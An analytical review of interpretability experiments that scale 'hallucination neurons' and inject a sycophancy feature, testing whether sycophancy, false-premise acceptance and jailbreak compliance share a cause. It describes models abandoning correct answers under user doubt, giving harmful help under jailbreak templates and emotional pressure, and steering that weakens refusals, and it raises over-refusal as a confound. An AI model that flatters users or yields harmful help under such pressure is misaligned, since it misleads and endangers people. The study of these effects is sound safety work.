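| Benchmark | What the model faces | What counts as compliance | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | a question with a false premise | answering without correcting the premise | GPT-4o |
| FaithEval, counterfactual part | a passage with invented facts and a question about it | choosing the answer that the passage supports | a fixed rule that reads the chosen option |
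| Sycophancy | an expression of doubt after its answer | changing a correct answer to a wrong one | a fixed rule, with GPT-4o as a fallback |
| Jailbreak | a forbidden question inside a jailbreak template | giving harmful information | GPT-4o, with 15 worked examples |

*Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) introduced FalseQA, a set of 2,365 human-written questions with false premises, such as "List a software that is developed by Edison." FalseQA is a good test of overcompliance because the models examined in the paper often had the knowledge needed to object. GPT-3 answered that tigers' eggs are larger than chickens' eggs, but it answered no when asked whether tigers lay eggs. Hu and colleagues argue that models have had little practice in rebutting false premises because such premises are rare in ordinary text, an explanation that does not involve any wish to comply.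 A few hundred training examples were enough to bring out larger models' ability to rebut false premises.

The sycophancy test uses five sets of questions covering mathematics, general knowledge and common misconceptions. After the model replies to the user's doubt, the researchers ask for a final answer. The sycophancy rate covers only questions that the model first answered correctly. Scaling the neurons may change which questions those are, so the rates at α = 0 and α = 3 may be based on somewhat different questions. The test also lacks a version in which the user says something neutral, which Huang and Cai used to distinguish giving in to the user from ordinary instability. Without that comparison, a model whose answers had only become less stable would look more sycophantic.

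The 390 forbidden questions in the jailbreak test cover 13 areas and come from work by Shen and colleagues on jailbreak prompts found in the wild. Gao and colleagues sampled replies with some randomness and cut them off at 256 tokens. They did not test the same questions without a jailbreak template, so the results can't show whether scaling changed the model's response to the template or its willingness to answer harmful questions in general.

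### What happened to the compliance rates

Raising α tended to increase compliance on all four benchmarks, with the models more likely to resist the user when the neurons were suppressed and to go along when they were amplified. The average slope was about 3.03 for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the three larger ones. If these figures are percentage points per unit of α, moving from full suppression to triple strength would raise compliance by about nine points in a smaller model and seven in a larger one.

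Those averages combine the four benchmarks, so they do not show how much of the change occurred in jailbreaks. They also cover the whole range of α, two-thirds of which is amplification, while a developer who hopes to make a model safer cares about suppression, between 1 and 0. If compliance changed linearly with α, then under the same reading of the units, switching the neurons off completely would lower it by only two or three points. The real curves were not straight, so suppression could have a larger or smaller effect on a particular benchmark.

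Gao and colleagues suggest that larger models are intrinsically more robust. This is possible, but they chose a separate set of neurons, with a separate penalty, for each model. A model may therefore show a shallower slope because its chosen neurons account for less of its output. With three models in each group, one unusual model could also produce much of the difference.

On FalseQA and the jailbreak test, compliance in some models fluctuated or fell for a while at intermediate values of α. Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model, became more sycophantic at first and then less so as amplification increased. Gao and colleagues think that strong amplification may push the model's internal state outside its range during training. Chance may also explain part of the jailbreak result. With 390 questions and random sampling, an attack success rate near 50% has a standard error of up to 2.5 percentage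 points, about as large as the average effect of changing α by one. Sampling noise cannot explain the fluctuations on FalseQA, because there the model always chose its most probable next token.

### Neurons that exist before instruction tuning

The researchers also asked when the neurons become linked to false answers. They applied the probes trained on the finished chat models, without retraining, to the corresponding base models, which have only been through pre-training. Base models continue text and do not naturally converse, so the researchers ended each question with the word "Answer:" and stopped the reply at the first line break.

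Neurons may be more or less active overall in a base model, which makes any fixed cut-off between "true" and "false" unreliable. Gao and colleagues therefore reported the AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. All six base models scored above 0.5, the level expected from guessing, on all three sets of factual questions, and the Mistral models exceeded 0.86 on TriviaQA.

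They also compared weights, calculating how far the direction of each neuron's input and output weights had turned between the base model and the chat model, and ranked all the neurons by this change. On a scale from 0 for the neuron that changed most to 1 for the one that changed least, a typical neuron would be at 0.5. The H-Neurons in Mistral-Small averaged about 0.97, so instruction tuning had hardly changed them. In the Gemma and Llama models, the averages were above 0.58. The difference from other neurons was statistically significant but, at the lower end, small.

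The selection method might account for some of this stability. A probe with an L1 penalty tends to favour inputs that vary over a wide range, which here means neurons that make large contributions. These neurons may have long weight vectors, and an update of a given size changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. Comparing H-Neurons with other neurons that contribute as much would show whether H-Neurons are unusually stable.

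Gao and colleagues conclude that hallucination originates in the goal of predicting the next token. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that the signal distinguishing false answers from true ones is present before instruction tuning. They did not scale the neurons in base models, so they have not shown that the neurons caused compliance at that stage. A neuron can keep its weights and still acquire a new effect if training changes the layers that use its output. If the neurons do promote compliance from the start, this is better explained by a tendency to continue any text plausibly than by a desire to please, since nothing in pre-training rewards a model for satisfying a user.

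### Does the experiment show a shared component?

The strongest evidence for a shared component is that the researchers found the neurons using only trivia questions, yet scaling those neurons moved compliance in the same general direction on all four benchmarks. The trivia questions involved no false premises, misleading passages, doubtful users or harmful requests. If the behaviours shared only a training pressure, there would be no reason to expect neurons chosen for their link with wrong trivia answers to affect jailbreaks. This experiment is the most direct test of the hypothesis described so far.

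Damage to the model could explain individual curves, but it does not easily explain the whole pattern either. Suppressing neurons at random might well leave a model too confused to produce harmful instructions or find the answer in a passage, which would lower compliance rates on two of the benchmarks. But lower compliance on FalseQA means that the model corrected more false premises, and a damaged model should correct fewer. Under amplification, a confused model might miss false premises and abandon correct answers, but it should be worse at giving usable harmful information.

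It is less clear what the shared component does. The FaithEval result is the best reason to doubt that it is specifically a tendency toward bad compliance. The benchmark scores these compliant answers as correct. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark paper that Gao and colleagues cite for their questions about invented things, also treats it as a failure when models fall back on common knowledge instead of following the passage. *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety tests, includes FaithEval because it matters for systems that retrieve documents and have a model answer from them. Less compliance after suppression therefore means the model has become worse at a legitimate task on this benchmark.

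Other parts of FaithEval would have tested overcompliance better. In some passages the answer is missing, and the model should say that it is unknown. In others, two documents disagree, and the model should point out the conflict. A model that answers anyway has overcomplied in the ordinary sense, and these tests don't count a correct answer as a fault.

One possibility that fits all four results is a component that controls how much weight the model gives to its prompt compared with what it learned in training. The false premise, the invented passage, the user's doubt and the jailbreak template are all in the prompt, and the compliant reply goes along with each of them. Such a component would be a common cause, but weakening it would be undesirable because many legitimate tasks depend on it.

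The December 2025 paper uses random neurons to judge how well the H-Neurons predict false answers, but describes no such control for the scaling experiments. A random set of the same size would probably be too easy a test anyway. Zhang and colleagues found that most neurons in Llama 2 7B produce very small outputs and only a few produce large ones, so a random set might have little effect even at triple strength. A better control would use neurons in the same layers that contribute about as much as the H-Neurons but do not predict false answers. If scaling those neurons changed compliance by a similar amount, the link with hallucination would be incidental.

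Later studies have used random neurons as controls, but they tested factual accuracy rather than jailbreaks. Cavus and colleagues found slightly larger effects than with random neurons, and *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found almost no effect on the hallucination rate. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadar, 2026) concludes that medical hallucinations are easy to detect from a model's activations but hard to correct by steering the neurons most associated with them. These findings don't settle whether the neurons affect jailbreaks, but they weaken the case that the neurons drive both hallucination and jailbreaks.

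The other missing comparison is a test for over-refusal. If suppressing H-Neurons made a model more reluctant to answer any question, compliance would fall on all four benchmarks, and the apparent common cause would only be the model's general willingness to answer. FalseQA could be used to check this, because Hu and colleagues had their writers turn every false-premise question into a true-premise one with as few changes as possible. The question about Edison's software, for example, is paired with one about Bill Gates's. Suppose suppression raised the share of false premises a model corrected from 60% to 70%. If the model still answered nearly all of the true-premise questions, it would have become better at telling the two kinds apart. If it also began objecting to another tenth of the true-premise questions, it would only have lowered its threshold for objecting. Gao and colleagues report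 results only for the false-premise questions.

A model can learn to reject false premises without rejecting many ordinary questions. When Hu and colleagues trained a model on FalseQA while continuing to show it ordinary questions, it recognised 86.7% of the false premises and wrongly rebutted only 1.4% of the ordinary questions. This result gives a standard for judging neuron suppression, but it does not show that suppressing a few neurons could do as well, because they trained the whole model and did not test jailbreaks.

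Gao and colleagues regard simply suppressing or amplifying hallucination-linked neurons as insufficient for effective control. They say that future methods will have to reduce hallucinations without making the model less useful.

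## Attempts to repeat and extend the neuron result

Gao and colleagues claimed that their neurons' activity predicts false answers, that scaling the neurons changes behaviour, and that they are a tiny, identifiable fraction of the network. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. For example, the neurons' activity could predict false answers even if scaling them had no effect on behaviour.

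Two teams tested the claims on factual questions in 2026, but not on jailbreaks. An independent replication repeated the jailbreak test on one small model, but its result depends on where the researcher cuts off the model's replies and how a judge grades them.

### Moving the probes to other subjects

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Snehit Vaddi and Pujith Vaddi tested whether neurons that predict wrong answers in one domain also predict them in another. They used five models with three to eight billion parameters and 1,000 items from each of six domains: trivia, law, finance, science, moral judgment and computer code. For each model, they trained one probe per domain with an L1 penalty, as in the original study, and tested each probe on all six domains.

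Probes averaged an AUROC of 0.783 on new items from the domain they were trained on, which means they would score the wrong answer higher than the right one in about 78 of 100 pairs. On other domains the average was 0.563, where guessing would give 0.5. Some probes did worse than guessing. In one model, a probe trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgment, so it usually scored right answers higher than wrong ones, although that test had only 66 items.

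Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons. However, the domains they tested differ in the type of task as well as the subject. Only the trivia questions were open-ended. The law and science questions were multiple choice, the finance task was to classify the sentiment of a phrase, and the other two tasks had only two possible answers. Misjudging the sentiment of a phrase is hardly a hallucination in the sense of inventing a fact.

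The type of task could explain much of the failure. If a model calls too much code vulnerable, most of its mistakes are "yes" answers, and a probe can do well by detecting "yes". The same probe will do badly on a task where most of the mistakes are "no" answers. The best transfer was between law and science, at 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both involve structured reasoning, but both also ask the model to choose from a list.

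Cavus and colleagues trained probes on three sets of open-ended questions (trivia, biomedical and web-search) and got AUROCs between 0.626 and 0.868 when they tested each probe on the other two sets. The signal seems to generalise across subjects to some extent, but less well across types of task.

The Vaddis also measured a neuron's contribution differently. For a neuron with activation z and output weights w, their score is:

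score = z · ‖w‖

Gao and colleagues divided the length of the neuron's term by the length of the layer's whole output. Without that division, a neuron's score can rise only because the whole layer is more active, and overall activity may well vary between tasks. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru and colleagues compared plain activations with the normalised measure on medical questions and found AUROCs within 0.003 of each other in almost every case. Normalisation therefore probably matters little within one subject, but this comparison does not show whether it matters for transfer.

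### Scaling neurons when the model cannot decline

Vaddi and Vaddi next multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 in three of the models, using 200 new questions per domain. Setting the activations to zero raised the rate of wrong answers by 0.0019, or about seven answers in 3,600 if the models answered every question. The p-value was 0.316, which means chance would produce a difference at least this large about 32% of the time if the neurons had no effect. Tripling the activations changed the rate by even less, and scaling random neurons barely changed it.

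Vaddi and Vaddi interpret the neurons as markers of hallucination that do not control it, at least in such small numbers. That is a fair reading for factual errors on these tasks, but the result is much weaker evidence against the compliance hypothesis, which concerns whether a model answers when it should not. In five of the six domains, every permitted reply was an answer, so a model that had become less compliant would still have had to pick an option and might well have picked the same one. Only the trivia questions, a sixth of the total, left natural room for "I don't know". Vaddi and Vaddi point out that Gao and colleagues measured overcompliance, not accuracy, and that the neurons may affect one without affecting the other.

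The same caution applies to Vankadaru and colleagues' finding that steering does not reliably correct medical hallucinations. Much of the test material comes from multiple-choice medical exams. The probes in this study also read the model's activity at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and still reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86. Since there was no false statement to detect yet, the probes may have been detecting that the question was hard or the subject unfamiliar, which would predict errors without causing them.

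### Why the choice of neurons is partly arbitrary

Cavus and colleagues repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B, one of the six original models, and on MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family. Detection worked again, with an AUROC for Gemma of 0.811 on trivia, 0.974 on biomedical questions and 0.628 on web-search questions. MedGemma scored somewhat lower on each. Cavus and colleagues say that two of their margins over the baseline exceed the original ones, but they are comparing AUROC with accuracy, which is measured on a different scale.

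The claim about location held up less well. In Gemma, the probes selected 22 neurons across the three sets of questions. Nineteen of these had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe had left out. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two neurons always rise and fall in proportion.

Correlation matters because of how the L1 penalty works. Suppose that neurons A and B always make exactly the same contribution, and that the best prediction needs a total weight of 2 on the pair. The probe can divide that weight in different ways:

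| Weight on A | Weight on B | L1 penalty (sum of the weights) | L2 penalty (sum of their squares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

All three rows give the same predictions and the same L1 penalty, so nothing in the data favours A over B. Real neurons are never identical, but small differences make the choice more extreme. If B's contributions are 5% larger in one sample of questions, a weight of 1.90 on B has the same effect as a weight of 2 on A, so the probe drops A and uses only B. A different sample could reverse the choice, even though the model hasn't changed. An L2 penalty, by contrast, is smallest when the two neurons share the weight.

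Cavus and colleagues checked for both effects. They refitted the probe on five resampled versions of the training data and compared the selected neurons using the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The index averaged 0.45, 0.47 and 0.69 for the three sets of questions. Two sets of ten neurons would score 0.43 if they shared six and 0.67 if they shared eight. When the researchers switched to an L2 penalty, at most a quarter of the originally selected neurons remained among the top-ranked ones, and none did for the web-search questions. The Vaddis retrained their probes from different random starting points and found similar instability, with an average Jaccard index of 0.467.

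Even so, the selection is far from random. Two random sets of ten, drawn from hundreds of thousands of neurons, would almost never share any. Which members of a correlated group the probe selects, and how many, seems arbitrary. Cavus and colleagues found nine or ten neurons using trivia questions, whereas Nguyen, in *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, found 38 in the same model with a procedure closer to the original.

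One of those 38 neurons shows that a large weight can misleadingly suggest a centre of control for hallucination. Its weight was 65% above the next largest, but in *Neuron 4288*, a page about this neuron, Nguyen reports that it had an AUROC of only 0.590 by itself, while the best single neuron reached 0.703. The neuron dropped out of the probe under a stronger penalty. A weaker penalty spread the signal over 219 neurons and moved this one to fifth place, and the larger set was more accurate.

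### A fall in accuracy

Cavus and colleagues also scaled the selected neurons. Silencing nine of them lowered Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 0.496 to 0.472, and silencing seven lowered MedGemma's accuracy on biomedical questions from 0.486 to 0.477. Both changes were statistically significant, and Cavus and colleagues take them as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect.

But silencing these neurons lowered the model's measured accuracy. If they caused false answers, accuracy should have risen or at least stayed the same. The model may have begun to decline more questions. The scoring program counted every refusal as wrong, so its scores could not distinguish greater caution from lost knowledge.

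Suppose the model was asked 500 questions and got 248 right before suppression and 236 right afterwards, for accuracies of 0.496 and 0.472. If 100 of the 264 replies that weren't correct after suppression were "I don't know", and none had been before, false answers would have fallen from 252 to 164, much as the compliance hypothesis predicts. If the model never declined to answer, false answers would have risen to 264. The reported accuracy after suppression would be 0.472 in both cases.

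The fall in accuracy may also reflect general damage to the model, and some results support this. Doubling the neurons' activations also lowered accuracy slightly, to 0.490 in Gemma, and in MedGemma it lowered accuracy more than silencing them did. Silencing the same number of random neurons in the same layers lowered Gemma's accuracy to 0.482, more than half the fall caused by silencing the selected neurons. The significance test compared the silenced model with the unmodified one, so it does not show that the selected neurons mattered more than random ones. In MedGemma, however, silencing random neurons raised accuracy to 0.504.

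How the neurons were selected may also have contributed. Gao and colleagues kept only neurons with positive weights, whose activity predicts false answers. Cavus and colleagues describe keeping every neuron with a non-zero weight. This could include neurons whose activity predicts correct answers, and silencing those might well cause mistakes. Cavus and colleagues also counted refusals as wrong answers in their training data, whereas Gao and colleagues excluded refusals.

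A test of general ability would have helped to show whether the model had become more cautious or had been damaged, and Cavus and colleagues call the lack of one the most important gap to fill. Even a minimal check is useful. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), which examines neurons linked to invented references, confirmed that the model still produced correctly structured output in every case with those neurons suppressed. This rules out a complete breakdown but not a loss of knowledge.

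### The jailbreak test repeated

Nguyen's replication measured compliance itself. It is a self-published project on a single model, Gemma 3 4B, without peer review, so its results deserve less confidence than its detail might suggest. According to *Week 2*, a progress report from the project, scaling the 38 neurons from zero to triple strength made the model follow misleading passages 6.3 percentage points more often and accept false premises 4.8 points more often. As a control, which Gao and colleagues did not describe for their scaling experiments, the project also scaled random sets of 38 neurons, and this had almost no effect on either measure. This is an easy control to pass because most random neurons contribute little, but the result makes it unlikely that disturbing just any 38 neurons would produce the same changes.

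In the test with misleading passages, Nguyen's prompt told the model to answer from its own knowledge if the passage conflicted with established facts. A model that followed the passage was therefore disobeying the user, and amplifying the neurons made this more common. If amplification made the model try harder to satisfy the user, it should have made this less common. The result fits better with the neurons making the model rely on whatever text is in its prompt. The *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger*, Nguyen's summary of the findings, likewise describes the effect as closer to following content than to obedience. The effect was also narrow, since 862 of the 1,000 answers stayed the same at every strength.

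For jailbreaks, Nguyen used 500 prompts from JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests combined with attack templates, and at first cut off each reply at 256 tokens, as Gao and colleagues had. The attack success rate rose by 6.2 points between zero and triple strength, which looked like a successful replication. But when Nguyen read the replies, many that the judge had rated safe had been cut off in the middle of a long disclaimer, before the harmful content began.

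Nguyen then ran the experiment again with a limit of 5,000 tokens, which no reply reached. The rates were now as follows:

| Strength of the 38 neurons | Harmful replies out of 500 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (silenced) | 152 | 30.4% |
| 1.5 | 161 | 32.2% |
| 3 | 167 | 33.4% |

The rise had shrunk to 3.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to 7.2, so it could be due to chance. According to Nguyen, the disclaimers were longest when the neurons were silenced, so a short limit hid more harmful content there than at triple strength and created much of the apparent effect. Even 3.0 points may be too high, because when Nguyen compared the judge with human labels on 75 full-length replies, nearly all of the judge's errors were harmful replies marked safe, most often when the neurons were silenced.

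Amplification did seem to make the harmful replies worse. On a graded scale, the share of replies with the most directly usable harmful content rose from 3.8% to 14.0%, and the warnings around it became thinner. Nguyen attributes this increase entirely to strengthening the neurons beyond their normal level. If that is right, suppressing them would not make a normal model's harmful replies less severe.

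The grading method affects even these conclusions. Nguyen later scored the same replies with two versions of a graded judge. The number of harmful replies rose clearly under one version but not under the other, although more replies were rated as giving substantial help under that second version. The jailbreak test also used only one random set of neurons as a control.

This does not refute the original jailbreak result, which came from six models and different templates. But Gao and colleagues used the same 256-token limit, so the length of the disclaimers could have influenced their figures too. They could check by letting the models finish their replies and judging the complete replies. For now, the evidence that these neurons affect false acceptance is stronger than the evidence that they affect how often jailbreaks succeed.

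### A shared cause could involve many neurons

The follow-ups support a real predictive signal, at least for open-ended questions, but found no unique set of neurons. The effect on factual error is disputed. The lack of a unique set doesn't rule out a shared component, because a component can consist of a large group of neurons that act together, and a probe needs to read only a few of them.

Suppose that 200 neurons all become more active when a model is about to go along with a bad request, and that later layers respond to their total. Because the neurons are correlated, any ten would predict the behaviour fairly well, and the L1 penalty would choose among them partly arbitrarily. Two teams could select entirely different tens and still be observing the same cause. Silencing either set would remove only a twentieth of the total, so behaviour might hardly change.

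Cavus and colleagues selected entirely different neurons for web-search and biomedical questions, yet the probe trained on web-search questions scored 0.809 on the biomedical ones. Vankadaru and colleagues found that 500 random neurons from the best layer detected medical hallucinations about as well as the best selected neurons, with AUROCs of 0.807 and 0.808 in one model. Careful selection helped only for sets of fewer than about 50 neurons.

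A signal that has no influence on behaviour could produce the same pattern. If many neurons respond to an unfamiliar subject, any few hundred of them will predict errors, even if none of them makes the model answer. To test whether the group influences behaviour, a researcher has to change the activity of the whole group, not just a few neurons. Vankadaru and colleagues came close to this by steering along directions computed from a layer's overall activity, which also failed to give reliable control. But they measured medical errors, so we still don't know whether such a group controls false acceptance or jailbreaks.

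Correlated neurons are interchangeable only for prediction. Two neurons can be active at the same time but push later layers in different directions because their output weights differ. The contribution measure ignores direction, so a probe built on it can't distinguish them. Nguyen found a similar gap between prediction and steering with sparse autoencoder features. In *A broader thesis, built from three anchors, inside one Gemma case study*, the features detect hallucination as well as the 38 neurons do (AUROC 0.848 against 0.843), but steering with them had almost no effect on compliance.

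Small sets of neurons can have large effects when researchers choose them in another way. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) selected ten neurons in Qwen3-4B with a diagnostic that runs the model twice on each prompt. On 50 prompts not used to select them, doubling the neurons' activations raised the number of wrong premises the model corrected from 22 to 36. The test was small, but the gain of 28 percentage points is several times larger than the changes in Nguyen's experiments. Neurons like these would be a better starting point for testing a shared component than neurons that only predict wrong trivia answers. The case for a common cause would be much stronger if scaling them also changed how often full-length jailbreak replies were harmful, while the model still answered harmless requests.

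## Training models to flatter less, then testing their refusals

Scaling neurons is informative only if the researcher has picked the right ones. Another approach is to change the behaviour itself through training, then test how the model responds to harmful requests. Wang and colleagues did this with sycophancy in September 2026, in the most direct test so far of whether a less sycophantic model is also better at refusing. Models that learned to flatter less were generally no better at refusing plain harmful requests. Some refused more often when the user added emotional pressure, though there are several possible reasons for this.

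### Choosing a sycophancy feature

The researchers used three base models from the Qwen3.5 family, with about 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they collected 1,400 requests in which agreeing with the user conflicts with good judgment, 200 from each of seven areas: bad plans, emotional validation, false premises, faulty reasoning, questionable actions, biased judgments and harmful requests.

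The model answered every request twice, once when told to be sycophantic and once when told to be independent. A sparse autoencoder then converted its activations into the strengths of 32,768 features (65,536 in the 9B model). Wang and colleagues scored each feature on each answer by averaging its five highest strengths over the first 128 tokens. They subtracted the score on the independent answer from the score on the sycophantic one, averaged the differences over all 1,400 pairs, and kept the feature with the largest average.

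Steering confirmed that the chosen feature affects behaviour. In the 2B model, adding it turned 128 of 146 independent answers sycophantic, and subtracting it made 109 of 190 sycophantic answers objective. The effect was weaker in the 9B model.

The choice of feature depended partly on refusal. In the seventh area, the sycophantic answer goes along with a harmful request and the independent one keeps to safety boundaries, so the feature may partly represent harmful compliance. This overlap makes an effect on refusal easier to find, so finding one is less convincing and finding none is more convincing.

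### Why supplying the feature leaves less of it behind

Wang and colleagues next trained each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary instruction examples. Standard fine-tuning on this mixture makes a model sycophantic. During training, they also steered the model along the sycophancy feature, with strength β, wherever it was predicting part of an answer, a method they call compensatory feature injection. They removed the steering before every test.

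Injecting sycophancy during training can reduce it afterward, because training changes the weights only as far as needed to produce the target answers. If the injection already pushes the model toward flattery, the weights need to change less, and the flattery the injection supplied disappears when the injection stops.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional model. Let a be the amount of sycophancy that the weights supply, a₀ the amount before training, and T the amount that the training answers call for. Training then minimizes:

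cost = (w/2) · (a + β − T)² + (ρ/2) · (a − a₀)²

The first part penalizes a poor fit to the answers, with weight w. The second represents the weights' resistance to change, with weight ρ. The minimum is at:

a = [w · (T − β) + ρ · a₀] / (w + ρ)

Suppose that T = 10, a₀ = 2, w = 3 and ρ = 1. Without injection, the weights supply 8 after training. With β = 4 they supply only 5, and the injection adds 4, so the model acts at a level of 9 during training. With β = −4 the weights supply 11 because they have to offset the injection. In general, injection changes what the weights supply by −β · w/(w + ρ). This explains why the sign should reverse, but doesn't guarantee that it will in a real network, which has far more than one dimension.

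The method adapts preventative steering, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They computed directions for traits such as sycophancy and hallucination, then added a trait's direction while training the model on data that would otherwise teach it that trait. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), Chen and Arditi taught a Qwen model 1,000 recent facts. Training raised its accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93% but also made it more prone to hallucinate. Adding the hallucination direction during training kept hallucination at its original level, with 79% accuracy on the new facts. Subtracting the direction after training also prevented the extra hallucination, but accuracy fell to 37%. They tested general knowledge too, but not refusals.

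Written instructions can have a similar effect. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a small Gemma model trained on arithmetic problems in which the user's proposed solution was always right. This training taught the model to agree with users even when they were wrong. The model did this less when the training prompts stated that the user was correct, presumably because the instruction already accounted for the agreement. Unrelated instructions, such as one to answer in English, worked poorly.

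Injection worked as predicted at modest strengths. The 35B model gave sycophantic replies to 345 of 400 test prompts after ordinary fine-tuning, and to 131 after fine-tuning with β = 5. Negative injection increased sycophancy.

The feature also affected sycophancy more than random features did. At strengths of 1, 2 and 5, reversing the sign of the injection changed the sycophancy rate by an average of 36.8 points in the 2B model, 6.5 in the 9B model and 41.0 in the 35B model. The largest change in the expected direction for any of three random features was 1.2, 0.8 and 15.0 points respectively. The difference was less clear at higher strengths, and in the 35B model random features could reduce sycophancy as much as the chosen one.

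### Less flattery with little change in direct refusal

To measure direct refusal, Wang and colleagues gave the models 296 clearly harmful requests from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench. They started with 390 requests and left out 94 that were harmless, had legitimate uses, or only broke a policy.

In the 2B model, injection lowered sycophancy by 43.0 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but direct refusal also fell by 7.1 points. In the 9B model, sycophancy fell sharply and refusal fell slightly. Only the 35B model improved on both measures, with sycophancy falling by 53.5 points and refusal rising by 1.7 points (five more refusals out of 296).

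Raising sycophancy had just as little effect on refusal. Negative injection made all three models much more sycophantic than ordinary fine-tuning did, but refusal stayed the same in the 9B model, rose slightly in the 35B model and fell modestly in the 2B model.

These results are hard to reconcile with a single component that drives both flattery and harmful help. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 2B model refused only about 42% of the requests and the larger two about 80%, so a ceiling effect doesn't explain the results. The few gains were not specific to sycophancy, since random features could match or exceed them.

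### The same requests with pressure added

Wang and colleagues then repeated the test with one of four endings added to each request. In these endings, the user praised the assistant, asked it to trust their judgment, called a refusal a betrayal, or said a refusal would be disappointing. Each request had the same ending for every version of the model.

The table shows the share of requests that each version refused. The last column comes from the unrounded counts.

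| Model | Version | Plain request | With pressure | Change in refusal when pressure is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | base | 41.9% | 65.2% | +23.3 points |
| 2B | ordinary sycophancy training | 41.9% | 57.4% | +15.5 |
| 2B | training with injection | 75.7% | 75.0% | −0.7 |
| 9B | base | 87.2% | 90.9% | +3.7 |
| 9B | ordinary sycophancy training | 78.4% | 65.5% | −12.8 |
| 9B | training with injection | 76.7% | 80.1% | +3.4 |
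| 35B | base | 88.9% | 91.9% | +3.0 |
| 35B | ordinary sycophancy training | 80.4% | 64.2% | −16.2 |
| 35B | training with injection | 85.8% | 90.5% | +4.7 |

Sycophancy training reduced refusal under pressure by 7.8 points in the 2B model, 25.3 in the 9B model and 27.7 in the 35B model. The versions trained with injection refused more often than those given ordinary sycophancy training, by 17.6, 14.5 and 26.4 points respectively. These gains were larger than the loss in the 2B model, a little over half of it in the 9B model and about 95% of it in the 35B model.

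The contrast is clearest in the 9B model, where injection led to 43 more refusals under pressure but five fewer refusals of plain requests. In the 35B model, injection led to 78 more refusals under pressure and 16 more refusals of plain requests.

Wang and colleagues also did a separate comparison using only the requests that both trained versions had refused when stated plainly. When they added pressure to the 35B model's 235 such requests, the version without injection gave harmful help on 54 where the version with injection did not, and the reverse never happened. For the 9B model, which had 221 such requests, only the version without injection gave harmful help on 29, and only the version with injection did on 2.

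This pattern suggests that eagerness to please weakens refusal mainly when the attacker appeals to it. If so, reducing sycophancy would help against flattery, guilt-tripping and appeals to loyalty, but do little against ciphers. The study included no ciphers or jailbreak templates, so this prediction remains untested.

### Is it really about pleasing the user?

The base models are a problem for this reading because all three refused more often when the ending was present, by as much as 23.3 points in the 2B model. People rarely tell an assistant not to refuse an innocent question, so the ending may have made the request look suspicious. The endings worked against the attacker until sycophancy training changed how the larger models responded. In the 2B model, the endings never lowered the refusal rate by more than a point, so renewed resistance to pressure can hardly explain its recovery.

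The 2B results also depend heavily on injection strength. Direct refusal was about 35% in the earlier test, which used β = 5, but 75.7% for the version in the table, which used β = 10 with the other listed training settings unchanged. The higher strength seems to have greatly increased refusal in general, with or without pressure. This weakens the original negative result, because a test at β = 10 would have suggested that reducing sycophancy greatly improves direct refusal in this model.

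The study also cannot show whether these gains are threshold shifts, because Wang and colleagues do not report how often the models refused harmless requests. A general shift is a less likely explanation for the 9B result, since direct refusal did not rise. But the model may have become more likely to refuse any request containing emotional language, including harmless questions from distressed users. Testing harmless requests with the same four endings would show whether this happened.

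Every ending combines an emotional appeal with an instruction to give the user a direct answer, and two explicitly tell the model not to refuse. These instructions resemble refusal suppression, the attack in which Wei and colleagues forbade apologies and disclaimers. Sycophancy training may have made the models more likely to follow such instructions without making them more responsive to emotional appeals. Separating the two effects would require one set of endings with only the appeal and another with only the instruction.

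Wang and colleagues chose versions after seeing some results, which adds further uncertainty. They used strengths of 10, 80 and 30 for the three models in the pressure test, compared with 5, 40 and 5 in the direct test, and they call the revised versions exploratory. Each result also comes from a single training run. Repeating the training with several random seeds, at strengths fixed in advance, would show how much of the recovery is reliable.

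The most important missing control is a test of random features under pressure. The appendices report random features for sycophancy and direct refusal, but not for this test. Since random features could match the gains in direct refusal, they might also produce some of the recovery. The negative injections don't replace this control because, in the 2B and 9B models, the researchers selected negative versions whose sycophancy was close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, which makes their similar refusals unsurprising.

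It is also unclear how much of the original loss of refusal came from sycophancy. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal, and the study has no comparison model trained on the independent answers to the same prompts. Some of the sycophantic training answers may have been to harmful requests, because the prompts used to measure sycophancy included such requests. If so, part of the training taught harmful compliance directly, and injection may have limited that compliance along with the flattery.

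The researchers did not measure whether the models recognised harm, only whether harmful replies acknowledged the danger. A model might recognise danger without mentioning it. Sycophancy training could also have made the larger models worse at spotting a harmful request surrounded by emotional text, which would produce the same drop in refusal without any tendency to please. The models' replies were cut off at 256 tokens, so longer preambles could have pushed some harmful help past the cutoff, as they did in Nguyen's jailbreak test.

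### Overlap with the refusal direction

Steering toward sycophancy can make a model easier to jailbreak for a reason unrelated to its tendency to please. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) added directions for various traits to six chat models as they ran. Steering toward sycophancy or openness generally raised attack success, which fits the idea that accommodating models are less safe. But steering toward coordination with other AI systems lowered attack success, though that trait has no apparent connection to refusal.

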